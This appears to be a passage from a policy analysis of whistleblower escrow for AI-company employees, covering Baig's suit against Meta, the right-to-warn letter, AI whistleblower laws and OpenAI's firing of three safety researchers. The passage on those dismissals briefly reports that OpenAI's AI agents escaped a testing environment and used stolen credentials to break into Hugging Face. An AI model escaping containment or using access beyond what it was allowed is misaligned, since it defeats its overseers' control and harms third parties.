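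Baig raised these problems with managers and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024. That November he reported Meta to the SEC and filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. In February 2025, Meta told him that it would include him in layoffs for poor performance. He sued in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) names Gibson as one of his lawyers, alongside an outside firm.

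Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance and that his claims distort its security work. It also disputes his description of himself as head of security, saying he was a software engineering manager with several directors above him. Gibson gave reporters emails in which Meta employees used that title. The Labor Department dismissed Baig's complaint, and its two letters are stronger evidence for Meta. One says that his reports probably did not qualify for protection and that repeated concerns about his performance or behaviour undercut any link to retaliation.

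Baig is the only plaintiff, and no source attributes his case to a match. GIJN says he approached Psst in its first year, and that Psst advised him on disclosure and found him an employment lawyer at no cost to him. He had gone to the SEC two months before the Safe opened. His case therefore shows how Psst's legal support can help someone who has already taken the risk of speaking alone.

Despite that support, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit in March 2026, though she allowed him to try again. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules or the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his warnings about cybersecurity did not relate to internal accounting controls. The ruling concerned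 what Sarbanes-Oxley protects and did not settle whether WhatsApp's security was as poor as he says.

Baig has since filed a fourth version of the complaint. In the latest reported step, Meta asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argues that Baig still has not shown that the managers who allegedly retaliated knew about his protected reports. His complaint says he told Zuckerberg about the SEC filing in a December 2024 letter, but that letter alone does not prove what those managers knew.

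## What the model offers employees of AI companies

Baig acted alone in reporting Meta to the authorities. An employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer of the most capable AI models could do the same or leave a sealed deposit in the Safe. Some current and former AI employees have asked for a "right to warn", the freedom to raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

| | Speaking alone | Sealed deposit | Right to warn |
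|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen first | One person decides to speak | A second person makes a similar deposit, and both agree to go further | One person decides to speak, trusting a law or a company's promise |
| Who hears first | A manager, an agency or a journalist | A Psst lawyer | The board, a regulator, an independent body or sometimes the public |
| Whether the conduct must be illegal | No, but most legal protection depends on it | No | No, under the 2024 letter or the proposed federal law |
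| Who bears the risk | The speaker | Both depositors, once they disclose | The speaker, who may have a claim against the employer |
| How long it takes | As long as the person hesitates | Until a match, which may never come | The report can be immediate, but a remedy may take years |

A depositor who asks Psst for a lawyer at once is in the position of someone speaking alone, though with free advice.

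### What happens to people who speak alone

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. It records 58 details of each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

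Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range reflects missing information). Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Speaking out damaged the careers of about half, though it helped between 17% and 30%.

Before they spoke, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Escrow mainly addresses the fear of retaliation. It may also ease the doubt, but it cannot give a regulator power over legal conduct.

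The sample includes only people who spoke out, succeeded and became well known, so it provides little evidence about the people escrow is meant for, who stayed silent because they thought they were alone. The same bias affects the finding that at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. Someone who holds only a fragment of the information is unlikely to become a famous whistleblower, so this finding is weak evidence against the Psst founders' view that knowledge is scattered.

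The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has reviewed more recent cases from AI and large technology companies. It considered more than 70 and published 22, six about named whistleblowers and sixteen about anonymous ones. All six named whistleblowers first tried to raise the problem internally, and in every case the company later changed something. Three later founded organisations, and one still works for the same employer. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. AIWI relied on public information and did not check it with the companies. Cases that changed nothing are also less likely to become known, so the next whistleblower's chances of seeing a change are probably lower than these six cases suggest.

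The anonymous cases are more relevant to Psst. All sixteen reached the public through journalists, mostly within a single year, so AI employees already have a way to speak anonymously without waiting for a match. In one case, more than 30 current and former workers at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material. A reporter with 30 sources can compare their accounts, which is much of what the Safe is meant to make possible. The three Meta insiders had each gone to someone different, so no reporter had all three accounts to compare.

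Employees who share information anonymously through the press can also be identified. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to employees' Slack messages, emails and documents, then used it to work out who had seen information that appeared in news stories. A company could identify matched depositors the same way if their lawyers gave a journalist details that only a few people knew.

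### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI without signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it. This put about $2 million of his vested equity at risk, which AIWI says was 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

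The letter argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. It also said that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
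2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

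The letter was itself a collective warning, and its thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous, found one another without an escrow. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, so many employees may already know which colleagues share their worries. The Safe would be more useful to someone who lacks those connections or doesn't dare ask around.

### Laws and company policies

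The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced with four colleagues in May 2025, would meet part of the letter's demands. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away, according to the National Whistleblower Center.

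Psst is one of 22 groups that wrote to the responsible committee in favour of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The committee had taken no action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*.

That month, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), so the amendment was not yet law. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has its own section against retaliation.

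California already has a narrower law, SB 53, which since January 2026 has protected employees whose job involves managing serious safety risks. They can report a breach of SB 53 or a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects only reports made to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. An engineer who thinks skipping a test was reckless may not be able to show a danger on that scale, and may not qualify at all if their job doesn't involve managing such risks.

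In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who report internally or to an authority. It also protects people who go public if those reports produce no adequate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The report must concern a suspected breach of EU law, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach.

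OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and SB 53 now requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. A company policy protects employees less than a law does, because the company that wrote it also decides, at least at first, whether an employee has followed it.

All these rules help people after they have spoken up, and an employee usually still has to show why the employer acted. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders have little way of knowing who is right.

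Escrow comes into play earlier than a federal whistleblower law would, because it affects whether people speak at all. The two could work well together. The law would give matched depositors a protected way to report dangers that break no law, which most American employees lack now. Escrow could bring forward people who would never use the law alone, though their lawyer would still have to take the concern to someone the law names.

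### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. At the start of October, about a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

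OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly explain what each person had done. Some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). A company has good reason to keep that private, whatever its attitude to safety.

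The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, and that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although he was its technical contact for the investigation. Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning monitorable, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang said an IT error had given her access to an executive's email, and that she had opened it by accident and reported it within minutes.

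OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The setting is consistent with hiding a leak, but is also a common precaution among people who work on security. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

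On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

The law may not help the researchers even if their account is right. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who says California law generally protects reports made to the government or inside the company, but not those made to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks California law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, and reserved judgment on the dismissals. The proposed federal law would not clearly protect such disclosures either, because it also mainly covers reports to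 the government and to managers.

Amber Scorah of Psst took the researchers' side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a commentary she wrote with Karl Koch of AIWI and Alex Turner, who has worked at a leading AI company. The commentary points out that OpenAI had signed a voluntary White House agreement to work with outside evaluators only two days before the dismissals. It argues that a company under such an agreement can share what it likes and hide the rest. This is a good argument for independent oversight, but it does not settle what the researchers shared. A company that lets in outside evaluators can still reasonably limit which employees share information with them and what those employees share.

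No report describes the three as clients of Psst, and they do not seem to have made a joint disclosure before OpenAI fired them. By their accounts, OpenAI had a different complaint about each of them. The case shows that an employer can dismiss several people at once, especially if it can find a separate policy breach for each, but it does not test whether matched depositors are safer. Being a group of three probably helped them more after the firings, when a joint letter drew the attention of reporters and members of Congress.

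The phone check is a more direct problem for Psst, which tells depositors to use personal devices and continues its conversations on Signal. Signal encrypts messages in transit, but that doesn't stop someone from reading them on an unlocked phone. Legal privilege should protect a client's messages to a Psst lawyer, unlike messages to an outside researcher, but the lawyer's name in a contact list could arouse suspicion. An employee whose company asks for a personal phone should speak to a lawyer before handing it over. Deleting messages at that point could make things worse, because people who expect a lawsuit may have a legal duty to preserve evidence.

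### How well escrow suits an AI company

Only a few people may know about a particular training run or failed test, which makes a match less likely and anonymity harder to keep. But work on a model can be divided among many teams, so the Safe could in principle connect an engineer who knows that a test was cut short with a colleague who knows what it would have found. This would work only if both recognised that something was wrong.

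Employees who hold equity have more to lose by speaking out. A sealed deposit doesn't put that equity at risk while it stays secret, but disclosing it does. Psst's defence fund could not replace a stake like Kokotajlo's, which was worth about 22 times Psst's 2024 revenue. It would help more if companies met the letter's demand to leave vested equity alone.

Many AI employees work outside the United States. British law can protect a Google DeepMind researcher in London who reports a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. It also protects disclosures made while getting legal advice. Two matched depositors in London and California could face very different risks from the same disclosure, and Psst would have to find a lawyer for each country. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States offer special visas to whistleblowers abroad, which could help people who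 have to leave their jobs and countries.

A company may release a dangerous model before a second deposit creates a match. Suppose that deposits about a problem arrive at random, one every six months on average. After the first, the chance that another arrives within a month is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%. According to AIWI, insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. At that pace, a company could easily test and release a model within the month.

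Psst answers that nobody has to wait, because a depositor can ask for a lawyer at once. This is the right choice when the danger is urgent, but the depositor gives up the protection of coming forward with others, and a lawyer can't make a regulator act in time.

The Hugging Face breach is an example of a danger that people had time to act on. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Two people with the same concern would have been enough for a match in the Safe, but the employees had already overcome the fear of speaking and needed someone who would act on their warning.

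### The case for better internal channels

The people who can delay a launch work inside the company. They can hear the technical details without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement, and they can fix a problem in days, whereas a journalist or regulator may need months to understand it. Employees seem to recognize this, since half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported internally first, as did the whistleblowers in all six of AIWI's named cases.

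Internal channels often fail, though. At least 83% of the final reports in Beri and Baker's sample went to someone outside the organization. AIWI says that in each of its anonymous cases the internal channel was missing, inadequate or part of the problem. A better channel would reach board members who do not answer to the executives in charge of the launch, and would tell the employee what the board members decided. The right-to-warn letter's proposal to include regulators and an independent expert body would make a warning harder to suppress.

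Such a channel could also use escrow, with an independent body holding reports until several employees raised the same issue. It would need an exception for urgent dangers. Employees might trust it less than Psst if the company paid for it, but far more of them would know about it, which would improve the chance of matching reports.

For now, an employee who wants to both complain to a manager and make a deposit has to consider which to do first. Complaining first will make them an obvious suspect if the story later becomes public, but depositing first and waiting may lose them the chance to have the problem fixed quickly. AIWI recommends getting legal advice, which Psst can provide, before raising a concern, even internally.
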